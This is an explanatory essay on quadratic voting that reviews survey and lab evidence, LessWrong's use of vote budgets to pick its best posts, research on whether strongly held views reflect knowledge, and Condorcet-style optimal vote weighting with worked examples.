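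Four results are too few to judge the rules by, so Casella and Sanchez used their respondents to simulate many more. They drew 10,000 imaginary electorates at random from each group and scored the rules on a scale where 0 is the result of a coin toss and 100 percent means that the side with more points always wins. They also tried several assumptions about how carefully people vote. On average, quadratic voting scored 98 percent in its group, where majority voting scored 94 percent. Storable votes scored 85 percent in the other group, where majority voting scored 71 percent. When the two groups were pooled, quadratic voting scored 97 percent, storable votes 94 percent and majority voting 89 percent. None of these differences in average scores was statistically significant.

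A minority won at least one initiative in about 30 percent of the quadratic voting simulations. When the simulated voters used respondents' actual ballots, 36 percent of the simulations with a minority victory left people worse off overall than majority voting would have. Respondents had concentrated their votes too much, so where quadratic voting went wrong, it gave minorities with strong preferences too much influence. It did better in the simulations when everyone also had one regular vote on each initiative.

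The test is limited because every respondent had exactly 100 points, so a person who cared desperately about all four initiatives counted for no more than one who hardly cared about any. Casella and Sanchez were measuring whether voters express their priorities well. The village with the playground would have shown no problem by their measure, since each parent would have put 25 points on the playground vote and each would-be parker 100.

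### Do credits track behaviour better than ratings?

Most of the remaining evidence comes from opinion surveys. Surveys usually use a Likert scale, on which people mark how strongly they favour or oppose something. There is no limit on how many questions a respondent can mark "very strongly". Several teams have tested whether a quadratic budget better measures what people care about.

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, surveyed American registered voters in February 2016 on ten proposals, including background checks for gun buyers and a ban on abortion. They randomly gave 1,095 people a seven-point rating scale, 1,048 people a quadratic ballot with 100 credits, and 1,055 people both in turn. People who used only the quadratic ballot took 132 seconds, compared with 102 for those who used only the rating scale. They also made about five revisions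 each, compared with one, and returned to roughly a third of the proposals, compared with a twelfth.

People also took fewer extreme positions under quadratic voting. Among those who used both methods, 13.1 percent chose an end of the rating scale for at least eight of the ten proposals, but only 7.2 percent cast three or more votes on at least eight. They had enough credits to take more extreme positions, since three votes on each of the ten proposals would have used 90 credits.

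To test whether the answers were related to behaviour, Quarfoot and colleagues asked respondents which issues they wanted information about so that they could take action. Of those who gave a proposal the highest rating, 42.3 percent asked for information about it, compared with 42.8 percent of those who cast at least three votes for it. But within the second group, people who had cast four or more votes asked more often than people who had cast three, a difference the rating scale would not have shown.

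This evidence is modest, because ticking a box takes little effort and a scale from −10 to 10 allows finer distinctions than a seven-point scale, with or without the quadratic rule. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) addressed both problems. They surveyed 3,551 people from a panel designed to represent the American population, again using ten issues and 100 credits. Besides the rating scale and the quadratic ballot, they tested a third method, which followed each rating with a question about how important the issue was to the respondent personally. Multiplying the two answers gave 23 possible scores, about as many as the quadratic ballot allows.

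They then gave people chances to act. Respondents could promise part of any $100 lottery prize they won to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. The researchers discovered too late that their funding rules forbade these donations, so the winners got the full $100. Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could reward or punish a stranger for his political donations.

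Votes bought with credits predicted donations better than ratings did, by a statistically significant margin. In the later tasks, the relationship between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong for credits as for ratings, although the smaller sample made the estimates less precise. The importance question strengthened the relationship by at most half, and chance could explain that improvement. Chance could also explain the gap between credits and the importance question in the later tasks.

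These comparisons are between people, so they bear on the worry about relative intensity. If equal budgets badly distorted the differences between people, the number of votes someone cast would be a poor predictor of whether she would act, but it was a fairly good one. However, the donation task also gave everyone the same $100, so it may have measured relative priorities too. Writing to a senator takes time and effort, which makes it a better test of how much people care in absolute terms, but the evidence from it is weaker.

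Cavaillé and colleagues also found that votes reflected what people stood to gain. On the rating scale, almost everyone strongly supported equal pay for women. With credits, the more votes respondents cast in favour, the larger the share of women among them. But 6 percent of respondents dropped out, compared with 1 percent on the rating scale, and noise increased roughly as much as information did. The researchers suspect that 100 credits were too few for some people and too many for others.

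If credits do better than ratings, the reason might be the budget, the rising price or both. *I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, one about public causes and one about the quality of a video. According to the research group's own summary, *In a nutshell* (Crowd Dynamics Lab, 2022), the researchers checked the answers by entering each participant in a lottery for $35 and asking how much of the prize the participant would give to each option, for example to charities working on each cause. Quadratic answers matched the donations better than ratings did, with a medium to large effect, as long as people had enough credits.

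A third experiment tested the budget and the quadratic price separately. One version kept the budget but charged the same for every vote, and another kept the quadratic price but removed the budget. Crowd Dynamics Lab reported that neither was significantly different from a rating scale, which suggests that a quadratic ballot needs both parts. The rising price seems to help people show which feelings are strong, which is hard to square with the view that it penalizes strong feeling. However, the results were preliminary, and finding no significant difference from a rating scale does not show that either version was worse than the full quadratic ballot. Cavaillé and colleagues still listed the role of the price as an open question in 2024.

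People find quadratic ballots harder. In Quarfoot and colleagues' survey, respondents rated the experience 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for ordinary ratings, and some complained that the credit limit kept them from saying how they truly felt. Some also seem to have spent credits on issues they had no opinion about, since suspiciously few people cast zero votes. A single vote may therefore reflect either mild support or a wish to use up leftover credits.

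In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the mental effort of quadratic voting by having 41 people fill in ballots with 6 or 24 options in a laboratory. Some used an ordinary quadratic ballot, while others sorted the options into positive, neutral and negative piles before voting. Those who sorted first spent more time on each option and jumped around the list less. In interviews, they described thinking more about their preferences and less about the mechanics. Real ballots can be far longer, such as the one with 136 proposals at Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon in 2019.

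Better surveys do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias report a recent pilot in Brisbane, Australia, in which city councillors received summaries of residents' opinions based on either credits or ratings. Councillors tended to vote the way residents leaned, to almost the same degree with both kinds of summary (slopes of 0.74 for credits and 0.71 for ratings). With fewer than thirty councillors, the pilot could have detected only a very large difference. The manuscript also describes the random assignment inconsistently, as by individual in one place and by suburb in another.

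Voters in a New York City trial seem to have liked the method well enough, with 80 percent satisfied. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* also reports that around 18 percent left part of their budget unspent, and takes this as a sign that some may not have understood the ballot. That may be right, but some may also have run out of things they cared about.

### Choosing the best posts on LessWrong

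The forum LessWrong has used a quadratic budget to choose the best posts of the year, and its users debated the rule publicly before trying it. *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* set out a plan to give about 500 established users 500 points each to spread over some 75 nominated posts, with the 25 to 30 winners going into a book. The first vote for a post would cost 1 point, the second 2 and the nth n, so v votes would cost v(v + 1)/2 points, or roughly half the square of v. Five votes for one post, eight for another and one for a third would cost 15 + 36 + 1 = 52 points. A user who spent everything on a single post could give it 31 votes. Users could also vote against a post at the same cost.

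One commenter worried that posts certain to win would lose votes. Once a post has enough votes to get into the book, further votes for it achieve nothing, so a sensible user moves her points to posts nearer the borderline. The commenter thought this might happen to *Embedded Agency*, a well-known series on the theory of agents. Users who kept voting for the favourites would be using their points to get those posts in, while everyone else could use theirs on other posts.

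A user's votes for a post should be proportional to its importance multiplied by the chance that an extra vote will make a difference. If she values two posts equally but thinks an extra vote is ten times as likely to matter for one of them, she should give that one ten times as many votes. Her ballot then no longer shows even her relative preferences. The organisers planned to publish interim results after the first of the two weeks of voting, which made such calculations easier. The commenter expected most users to vote in good faith but still thought the problem could be real. Another user expected strategic voting to be normal, since the rule makes people think about what each extra vote will achieve.

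Another worry, which the plan acknowledged, was that many users could not tell good technical posts from bad ones. Many of the nominated posts were technical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The plan's replies were that the best of this work could have books of its own, that some of it would be useful to ordinary readers anyway, and that users who could not judge a post could go by the opinions of people they trusted.

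The budget itself helps specialists a little. A researcher who divides her points equally among the five alignment posts she has studied can give each of them 13 votes. A user who spreads his points equally over all 75 posts can give each of them 3, so the researcher has more than four times his influence on those five. An enthusiast who has misunderstood the same five posts can have as much influence as the researcher, because points reflect how people want to distribute their influence, not whether they are right.

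Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting methods, was sceptical of the plan. He argued that the mathematical case for quadratic voting assumes individuals vote strategically, but people mostly do so when there are factions, and factions coordinate. He thought quadratic voting resists coordinated groups no better than other methods, and possibly worse, and that fixing each problem would create two more. He was about 70 percent confident in each of these points and 50 percent confident that the plan was a bad idea.

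Quinn later softened his view, saying that LessWrong's users were engaged, mathematically minded and not very factional, which made the review "nearly the ideal use case for quadratic voting". He suggested letting people give plain scores if they preferred, with the software rescaling these to carry the same weight on average as the quadratic ballots.

The effort of voting bothered people too. The post's author could fill in a ballot for all 75 posts in about 20 minutes, but a colleague needed two hours of hard work. LessWrong went ahead with the vote in January 2020.

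By the review of 2020's posts, held over the winter of 2021–22, users were voting with seven buttons per post. The software still deducted points in the background but did not show the running total. *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?* asked whether anyone wanted the detailed ballot back. So far 175 users had voted, 73 of them on five posts or more, and most had spent far fewer than their 500 points. The organiser who wrote the post was inclined to leave the ballot as it was, because the new votes seemed to reflect how good people thought each post was, whereas the previous year's had felt more like an arbitrary sorting. The organiser also disliked a trick that quadratic voting encourages. The first vote against a post uses the fewest points, so a user can help her favourites by giving −1 to everything else, and nobody can then tell what a −1 means.

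On the new ballot, the highest score, 9, used 45 points, so a user could give it to eleven posts before running out. Most users never came near the limit. For them the ballot worked like an ordinary rating scale, because strongly supporting one post no longer limited how much they could support the others.

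## Strong preferences, high stakes and knowledge

The argument also depends on its third premise, that strong preferences often come from knowledge. A ballot records how many votes a person cast but not why. The engineer wants the footbridge closed because she has seen the cracks. A neighbour could want it closed just as badly because his daughter crosses it every day, or because he has read an alarming but false claim about bridges.

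### Stake, confidence and competence

Suppose a village can afford one new well and must choose between an eastern and a western site. Everyone wants clean water, only one site has it, and nobody knows for certain which. Three people vote for the eastern site.

A mother of four has no other water supply, so her stake is large, but she knows little about the ground. She has heard that a tannery once stood to the west, and her confidence, the probability she gives to her own view being right, is 0.6. A hydrologist has tested both sites, and her confidence is 0.9. She spends only weekends in the village and can bring bottled water, so her stake is small. A dowser, who searches for water with a forked stick, also visits only on weekends. His confidence is 0.9 too, but his stick finds clean water no more often than a coin toss would, so his competence is only 0.5.

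Stake and confidence together determine how strongly each of them prefers the eastern site. A voter with stake s and confidence q expects her preferred site to leave her better off by s with probability q, and worse off by s with probability 1 − q. Her expected gain is

qs − (1 − q)s = s(2q − 1).

At a confidence of one half this is zero, and at certainty it equals her whole stake.

| Voter | Stake | Confidence | Competence | Expected gain, by the voter's own estimate | Expected gain in fact |
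|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Hydrologist | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Dowser | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

All three have a preference intensity of 2. If they think they have the same chance of changing the result, they buy the same number of votes, so someone counting the ballots cannot tell them apart.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the voters disagree about. If the villagers wanted different things, the mother's large stake would be a good reason to give her more votes. But here they all want clean water, and how much a mistake would hurt her is no evidence about where to find it.

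Differences in stake can also outweigh differences in confidence. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so going from 0.6 to certainty multiplies intensity by five, but stakes have no upper limit. A farmer with a stake of 100 and a confidence of only 0.55 has an intensity of 10, four times what the hydrologist's would be if she were certain.

### How learning changes intensity

Premise 3 is partly right. A voter is calibrated if her confidence matches her competence, so that when she is 80 percent confident, she is right about 80 percent of the time. If a calibrated voter's stake stays fixed, learning more tends to make her preference more intense.

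Suppose the mother can order a water test that picks the clean site 80 percent of the time. Given her starting view, the test has a 56 percent chance of favouring the eastern site, which would raise her confidence to about 86 percent and her intensity to 7.1. It has a 44 percent chance of favouring the western site, which would make her switch sides with a confidence of about 73 percent and an intensity of 4.5. Her intensity after the test would average 6, up from 2 before it.

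A particular piece of evidence can still weaken a preference. If the test were right only 60 percent of the time, a result in favour of the western site would cancel the story about the tannery and leave her indifferent. A result in favour of the eastern site would raise her intensity to 3.8. Her expected intensity would stay at 2, because a test this weak could not make her switch sides. In general, a calibrated voter can expect evidence to raise her intensity only if it might make her switch sides, and she can never expect it to lower her intensity.

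So among calibrated voters with equal stakes, the better informed will usually cast more votes, though not necessarily in the best proportion. This can fail when voters are poorly calibrated, like the dowser, who became more confident without becoming more competent. How many voters are like him is an empirical question.

### Do people who care about an issue know more about it?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described the electorate as a collection of "issue publics", groups of people who each follow the few questions that matter to them. If he was right, people who cast many votes on a question would tend to be those who follow it.

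Some later research is consistent with this. Jon Krosnick's *Government policy and citizen passion* (1990) reports that people who attach great personal importance to a policy issue tend to think about it often, see rival candidates as further apart on it, and rely on it when choosing between them. But voters can see two candidates as far apart and still be wrong about where they stand. Robison's *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?* points out that Krosnick's studies did not show that these perceptions were accurate.

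The other research Robison reviews is also mixed. In surveys and experiments, Holbrook and colleagues (2005) found that people recalled candidates' statements more accurately on issues they considered important. Henderson (2014) found that members of groups likely to care about an issue learned more about it, although such groups include people who care little. Price and colleagues (2006) found that people who considered health care important knew somewhat less about health policy, but chance could explain the difference once the researchers controlled for other factors.

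Robison then ran a more direct test with a survey that questioned the same Americans repeatedly during the 2008 presidential campaign. In January, respondents rated how important most of the issues it covered were to them. Between June and November, they placed Barack Obama and John McCain on ten policies, and Robison counted an answer as correct if it put Obama to the left of McCain. Importance significantly predicted knowledge in only two of 38 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. People also did not learn more about an issue when it became more important to them during the campaign. A survey from 1974 to 1976 gave similar results.

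This is stronger evidence against the idea that caring about an issue leads people to learn about it than against using intensity as a signal of knowledge. Robison controlled for general political knowledge, interest in politics and attention to the news. If people who care about immigration know more about it only because they follow politics closely, these controls would hide the connection, but people who vote strongly on immigration would still tend to be well informed about it.

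The test also measured whether people knew where candidates stood, not whether they could tell which policy would work better. Respondents tended to rate every issue as important, so Robison suspects that some gave the answer they thought they should. A limited budget of credits might separate those people from the ones who really care, but finding out would require repeating the test with credits.

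### Do people with extreme views know less?

Most of the evidence against premise 3 concerns extreme views, which are not quite the same as strongly held ones. Someone can care deeply about a moderate policy, or hold an extreme opinion and do nothing to advance it.

Voters can become extreme without becoming well informed if they mistake repetition for evidence. Suppose a voter with no initial opinion reads ten posts that favour the same side, each by a writer who is right 60 percent of the time. She should be 98 percent confident if the writers reached their views independently, but only 60 percent confident if nine of them copied the tenth. If she doesn't notice the copying, her preference will be nearly five times as intense as the evidence warrants.

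Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, build a theory on this mistake. Their example is a woman who judges the national economy by the number of unemployed people in her neighbourhood. If she overlooks that they all worked at the same factory, she will think she has a lot of evidence and favour more drastic policies than she otherwise would.

Ortoleva and Snowberg tested the theory on about 2,900 Americans in 2010. Respondents estimated the current rates of unemployment and inflation, predicted the rates a year later, and said how sure they were. The researchers measured overconfidence as the confidence that remained after accounting for accuracy. People whose overconfidence was one standard deviation higher held views that were, on average, 12 to 28 percent of a standard deviation more extreme, depending on the method. On its own, overconfidence explained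 5.5 percent of the variation in extremeness.

The economic questions do not seem to have caused this result. In a 2011 survey of 989 people, Ortoleva and Snowberg also asked about general knowledge, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, and found a connection of about the same size.

People who got news from more kinds of media were more overconfident and more extreme. The theory predicts this if much of the news repeats what people have already heard, although overconfident people may also seek out more news. Men were more overconfident than women by nearly half a standard deviation, so a rule that gives confident people more votes would probably favour men. Overconfidence had no clear connection with education or income.

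Overconfident people were also more likely to vote. Each standard deviation of overconfidence was associated with between 7 and 19 percent higher turnout, although the association could be due to chance when the analysis included every control. In Ortoleva and Snowberg's model, a person votes if her confidence is far enough above one half to outweigh the trouble of voting. The factor 2q − 1 in the formula for intensity is twice that distance. Anyone who votes because of overconfidence in their model would therefore also buy too many votes under quadratic voting.

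None of this shows that people with extreme views know less than others. Two groups can be equally well informed even if one is more confident, in which case the extra confidence is useless as a sign of knowledge. In *The association between political orientation and political knowledge in 45 nations*, De keersmaecker, Schmid and colleagues (2024) compared 63,544 people's scores on tests of political facts, such as the name of the finance minister, with where they placed themselves on a left-right scale.

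The most common pattern, found in 15 countries including the United States and Britain, was that the moderate left and the moderate right knew the most. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that both extremes know more than the centre, which was roughly true in Hong Kong. Political position explained just 3.7 percent of the variation in American scores and no more than 9 percent in any country, so it is a poor guide to how well informed someone is.

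### The illusion of understanding

A well-known set of experiments seemed to show that people hold extreme views because they don't realise how little they understand. Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how policies would work. According to *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), people then felt they understood the policies less well, and their positions became more moderate. Listing reasons for a position did not have these effects.

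Later studies have replicated only part of this. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, by Crawford and Ruscio (2021), reports three attempts to repeat the experiments, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding less after trying to explain a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, by Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), reports a larger study in which people who explained their understanding took more extreme positions, according to the entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* in FORRT's register of replications. People do seem to overrate their understanding of policies, but a voter who discovers this may still cast just as many votes.

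Stronger evidence comes from surveys about scientific questions, where researchers can compare what people think they know with what they do know. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019), 501 Americans rated how strongly they opposed modified food and how much it worried them. Those ratings come closer to measuring intensity than a position on a left–right scale does. Stronger opponents tended to score lower on 15 questions about science and genetics, yet thought they understood the subject better. Both relationships were modest, equivalent to correlations with opposition of about −0.2 for knowledge and 0.3 for self-rated understanding.

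Most scientists consider genetically modified food safe to eat, but a genetics quiz would be irrelevant to someone who opposed it for reasons unrelated to safety. Fernbach and colleagues asked about reasons in a follow-up with 537 people, and 73 percent gave food safety or health as their main one. Surveys in the United States, France and Germany also found that stronger opponents rated their own knowledge more highly, although their lower quiz scores were statistically significant only in the United States.

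The pattern does not extend to every issue. In a parallel survey of 499 Americans about climate change, Fernbach and colleagues found no significant connection between extreme views and either kind of knowledge. They suggest that on a polarised issue people adopt the views of their own political side, whatever they know. A strong vote on such an issue might reflect political loyalty more than how much the voter knows.

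A later project led by Nicholas Light covered seven scientific issues as well as covid-19. *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022) reports that, with the issues taken together, the people most opposed to the scientific consensus knew the least and thought they knew the most. The first two of its five studies had 3,249 participants, according to Naked Capitalism's *Knowledge Overconfidence* (2022), which adds that overconfident people were willing to bet on their performance in a test. A rule that charges for votes may therefore deter people who only pretend to be sure, but those who sincerely overestimate their knowledge will pay.

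Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,051 British adults for *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, and looked at enthusiastic supporters as well as strong opponents. They asked whether scientists exaggerate the benefits of genetics, and whether people could trust those in charge of it. People who answered strongly in either direction tended to rate their own understanding higher (correlations of 0.30 and 0.24), but only the most positive people had knowledge to match their confidence.

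This may help explain an apparent conflict with *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, which reports that people who felt they knew more were more likely to accept that modified food is safe. If confident people hold extreme views on both sides, the overall link between confidence and acceptance will depend on how many of them a survey finds on each side.

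Fonseca and colleagues' evidence suggests that a strong vote for genetic research would be some sign of knowledge, but a strong vote against it would not. A town could use this only if it already knew which side was better informed, which is what counting strong votes was supposed to reveal. Sometimes neither side is better informed. *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* reports that strong supporters and strong opponents of restrictions both tended to know less about the disease.

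### How well people judge their own knowledge

Even if people with strong views know as much as everyone else on average, their confidence is useful only if it is higher when they are right. Popular Science's *People with extreme political views have trouble thinking about their own thinking* describes a study that tested this with a factual question unrelated to politics, first on 381 people and then on another 417. People at both political extremes were worse at judging whether their own answers were correct.

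Researchers disagree about whether the least informed people are also the most overconfident. PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* reports this pattern in a study of 216 Americans who answered 60 questions about politics. Hall and Smith (2026), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, looked for the same effect among students taking an introductory politics course and found little evidence of it, according to PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*. The disagreement may partly reflect who took part, since neither politics students nor people who answer online surveys for money are typical voters.

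People with strong views do not seem to be much worse at learning from evidence. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2026) reports two studies, with 6,181 American participants in total, designed jointly by researchers who disagreed on the question. People with more extreme politics changed their beliefs slightly less in response to evidence. According to PsyPost's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?*, the effect of one standard deviation of extremism was less than 1.5 points on a 200-point scale. Shauna Bowes, one of the researchers, suspected that earlier studies had found larger effects because their measures of rigidity partly measured ideology.

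### When intensity is a usable signal

The evidence for premise 3 is too weak to make it a general rule about voters. The evidence for the opposite generalisation, that people who feel strongly are ignorant, is not much stronger, since most of the connections between strength of feeling and knowledge are small and some disappear when the issue changes. Whether strong votes indicate knowledge therefore depends on the voter and the issue.

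An investment club is a favourable case because its members can have equal stakes. Suppose ten friends have each put in the same amount of money and are voting on whether to buy shares in a company. They all gain or lose equally, so a member who wants to cast many votes must be more confident than the others. In the village, the organisers could work out each person's confidence by dividing the intensity of her preference by her stake, which gives 0.2 for the mother and 0.8 for the hydrologist. But they would have to know the stakes, and people might misstate them to gain influence.

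The club's members also find out how their choices turn out. Luck hides the pattern for a while, but someone who is always sure and usually wrong has a chance to notice. Voters in large elections have less chance. As Ortoleva and Snowberg point out, one person's vote rarely decides anything, so someone who chooses badly fares no worse than someone who chooses well and gets little help in discovering her bias. Even after correcting for stakes, the dowser would score 0.8, the same as the hydrologist, and only a record of his past predictions could show that his confidence is misplaced.

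It also helps if caring about a question leads people to learn about it. A member who is keen on a company can read its accounts and gain information that the others lack. If she reads ten articles that all repeat the company's press release, she gains confidence but very little information. Robison's results suggest that, at least in politics, we shouldn't assume that people who care will learn.

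The engineer may well meet all of these conditions, since her stake is ordinary, she learned about the bridge by inspecting it, and her profession gives her chances to find out when she is wrong. Her neighbours could learn this by talking to her, but they couldn't tell it from her ten votes.

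## How much weight an informed voter should have

Even if the engineer's neighbours know that her ten votes came from an inspection, they still have to decide how much weight to give an inspection. Premise 2 of the three-step argument is that quadratic voting reduces some people's influence below what it should be. Total value was a reasonable standard for "should" when voters wanted different things, but when they all want the same thing, the natural standard is the group's chance of choosing correctly. For some groups, a formula gives the weights that maximize this chance.

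### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result about such groups is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet. It applies to a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is right, with an equal vote for everyone. All voters have the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and they make their mistakes independently, so one voter's mistake is no sign that another has made one. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time with 5 voters, 75 percent with 11 and 98 percent with 101.

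Equal votes can also let a small informed minority decide the outcome. If 300 people know the answer and another 10,000 guess, the guesses nearly cancel out, typically leaving one side ahead by about 100 votes. Because the 300 all vote the same way, the right answer wins more than 99 percent of the time, even though they make up only 3 percent of the electorate. Political theorists call this the miracle of aggregation.

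Both results need voters who are, on the whole, better than chance. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considers someone who has no evidence about voters' competence and treats each voter's as a separate draw from a distribution averaging one half. He proves that the majority's chance of being right then almost surely fails to approach certainty as the electorate grows. The proof relies on the separate draws. If all voters had the same unknown competence, the majority in a large electorate would be reliable whenever that competence exceeded one half. If the evidence points to voters who are worse than chance, that majority can be almost certain to be wrong. The theorem can't show that voters know anything, so anyone who appeals to it has to supply evidence that they do.

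### Weighting voters by their log-odds

When voters differ in competence, equal votes are no longer best. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best weights in 1982. As Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate the theorem, it assumes that voters err independently and that the two options are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. The group then makes the fewest mistakes if it gives a voter with competence p a weight of

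log(p/(1 − p)),

which is her log-odds weight.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Of the five hikers at the fork, the one who walked the route last summer has a competence of 0.9, so the odds that she is right are 9 to 1. The other four each have a competence of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds between left and right start even, and each independent judgement multiplies the odds in favour of the branch it supports by p/(1 − p), where p is the hiker's competence. If the informed hiker says left and the other four say right, the odds in favour of left are 9/1.5⁴, or about 1.8 to 1. Left is still the better choice, with a 64 percent probability of being right.

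Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If each hiker's vote has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), the branch with the greater total is always the one more likely to be right. No rule can do better than always choosing that branch.

A voter who does no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero, and the weight grows without limit as competence approaches 1. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the group should do the opposite of what they recommend. Romaniega Sancho thinks few electorates would accept reversing people's votes, and proposes weights that rise with competence but never fall below one. He shows that such weights can make a large electorate reliable for almost any mixture of competence, even if the organisers measure competence with some error.

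The formula doesn't include stakes, so the mother of four in the village with one well would get no extra weight for having more to lose.

Less informed voters can sometimes improve a group's decision even when experts also vote. Romaniega Sancho gives the example of two experts who are each right 90 percent of the time and three other voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. The group is right 90 percent of the time if it follows one expert, and 87.7 percent if it decides by simple majority. If each expert's vote counts three times as much as each other voter's, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time, because the three others break the tie when the experts disagree.

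### How close quadratic voting comes

Under quadratic voting, people with stronger preferences cast more votes. If the hikers have equal stakes and each is as competent as she thinks she is, the intensities of their preferences are proportional to 2p − 1. If they also perceive the same fixed probability of being pivotal, their votes are proportional to 2p − 1 too. The table compares these votes with the ideal weights, with both scaled so that a voter with a competence of 0.6 has a value of 1.

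| Competence | Votes under quadratic voting | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 11.3 |

The two columns are close for moderately competent voters. Writing x for 2p − 1, the log-odds weight equals 2(x + x³/3 + x⁵/5 + …), so votes proportional to x match its first term. The later terms matter only when x is large. As p nears 1, the votes approach five times those of a voter with p = 0.6, while the ideal weight rises without limit.

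So premise 2 is true of the hiker who knows the route. She should have 5.4 times the weight of each of the others, but quadratic voting gives her 4 times. How much this hurts the group depends on who else is voting.

| Rule | One voter at 0.9, four at 0.6 | One voter at 0.99, twenty at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 78.6% right | 87.1% right |
| Votes proportional to 2p − 1 | 89.5% right | 97.3% right |
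| Log-odds weights | 90% right | 99.0% right |

With log-odds weights, the four less informed hikers cannot outvote the informed one, so the group is right exactly as often as she is. With votes proportional to 2p − 1, the four can tie with her if they all disagree with her, and a coin toss then decides. This happens less than 4 percent of the time and lowers the group's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The shortfall matters more in the larger group, where thirteen of the twenty others can overrule the near-certain expert even when the remaining seven side with her. That group makes 2.7 times as many mistakes as it would with ideal weights, and about 13 times as many if everyone has one vote.

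These percentages come from a worked example, not an experiment, and they depend on every assumption in it. If the informed hiker had a quarter of the others' stake, she would cast no more votes than each of them, and the group would again be right 78.6 percent of the time. If she were guessing but sincerely 90 percent sure, the group would be right about 53 percent of the time with votes based on 2p − 1, compared with 65 percent with one vote each.

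Berend and Kontorovich find the same weakness in weights proportional to p − ½, which differ from 2p − 1 only in scale. A group using them cannot exploit a single highly competent expert as it could with log-odds weights. But they study these weights because groups often have to estimate competence from a few past answers. A forecaster who has been right three times out of three has an estimated competence of 1, and hence an infinite log-odds weight. Someone who began by thinking all levels of competence equally likely would put the forecaster's chance of being right next time at only four in five. When a group knows this little about its experts, there is a case for a rule that gives no one overwhelming weight.

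### When less informed voters abstain

The figures for quadratic voting assume that a vote is equally likely to matter whether it is right or wrong, which is often false among people with a common goal.

Suppose only two of the hikers reach the fork, the one with a competence of 0.9 and one with 0.6. Each has one vote, and they toss a coin if they disagree. If the less informed hiker abstains, they take the correct branch 90 percent of the time. If she votes, that falls to 75 percent. Her vote matters only when they disagree, and then the other hiker is right 86 percent of the time.

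*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) gave this problem its name. In its model, less informed voters with no private reason to favour either candidate do better to abstain, even though voting is no burden. A large share of the electorate abstains, although each of them would rather vote for one candidate than for the other.

Under one person, one vote, an informed voter can have all the weight she should if less informed voters abstain. If the four less informed hikers abstain, the group of five is right 90 percent of the time, the same as with log-odds weights and slightly better than the 89.5 percent with votes proportional to 2p − 1.

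The four hikers may not all stay out, though, even if each of them reasons correctly. If three of them are going to vote, the fourth should vote too, since the group is right 78.6 percent of the time with her vote and 75.6 percent without it. Everyone voting is therefore an equilibrium, but a much worse one than having the four stay out. The obvious remedy is for the hikers to talk before voting.

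*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) studies a large electorate in which competence, the probability of being right, varies smoothly from 0.5 to 1. Everyone has a tentative opinion, knows how likely it is to be right, and may vote or abstain at no cost. In equilibrium, people vote if their competence is above a threshold. When competence is spread evenly, the threshold is about 0.71 and 59 percent of people vote. If experts are rarer, the threshold falls to 0.64 and turnout to 52 percent. Even in an electorate whose best member is right only 51 percent of the time, 44 percent of people abstain.

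People with a competence of 0.72, which is below average when competence is spread evenly, still have reason to vote in an electorate with thousands of near-certain experts. One person's vote matters only if the result is very close, and a close result means that unusually many of the experts have made a mistake. McMurray proves that the group is most likely to be right at an equilibrium level of turnout. Making everyone vote would lower that likelihood, and so would persuading the least informed current voters to stay at home.

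When poorly informed people abstain, they in effect transfer weight to those who know more. But the transfer is crude, because a voter at 0.72 counts as much as one at 0.99. McMurray points out that weighting votes by quality would be better still, and mentions multiple votes as one way to make the ballot less coarse.

A rough calculation shows how much better. Take his even spread of competence, and suppose that log-odds weights would need 100 voters to reach some very low risk of error. Votes proportional to 2p − 1 would need about 105 voters to do as well. One vote each with free abstention would need about 125, and one vote each with everyone compelled to vote would need about 160. Abstention therefore recovers over half of what compulsory equal voting loses, and votes proportional to 2p − 1 would recover most of the rest. (The ratios hold only for large electorates whose members err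 independently.)

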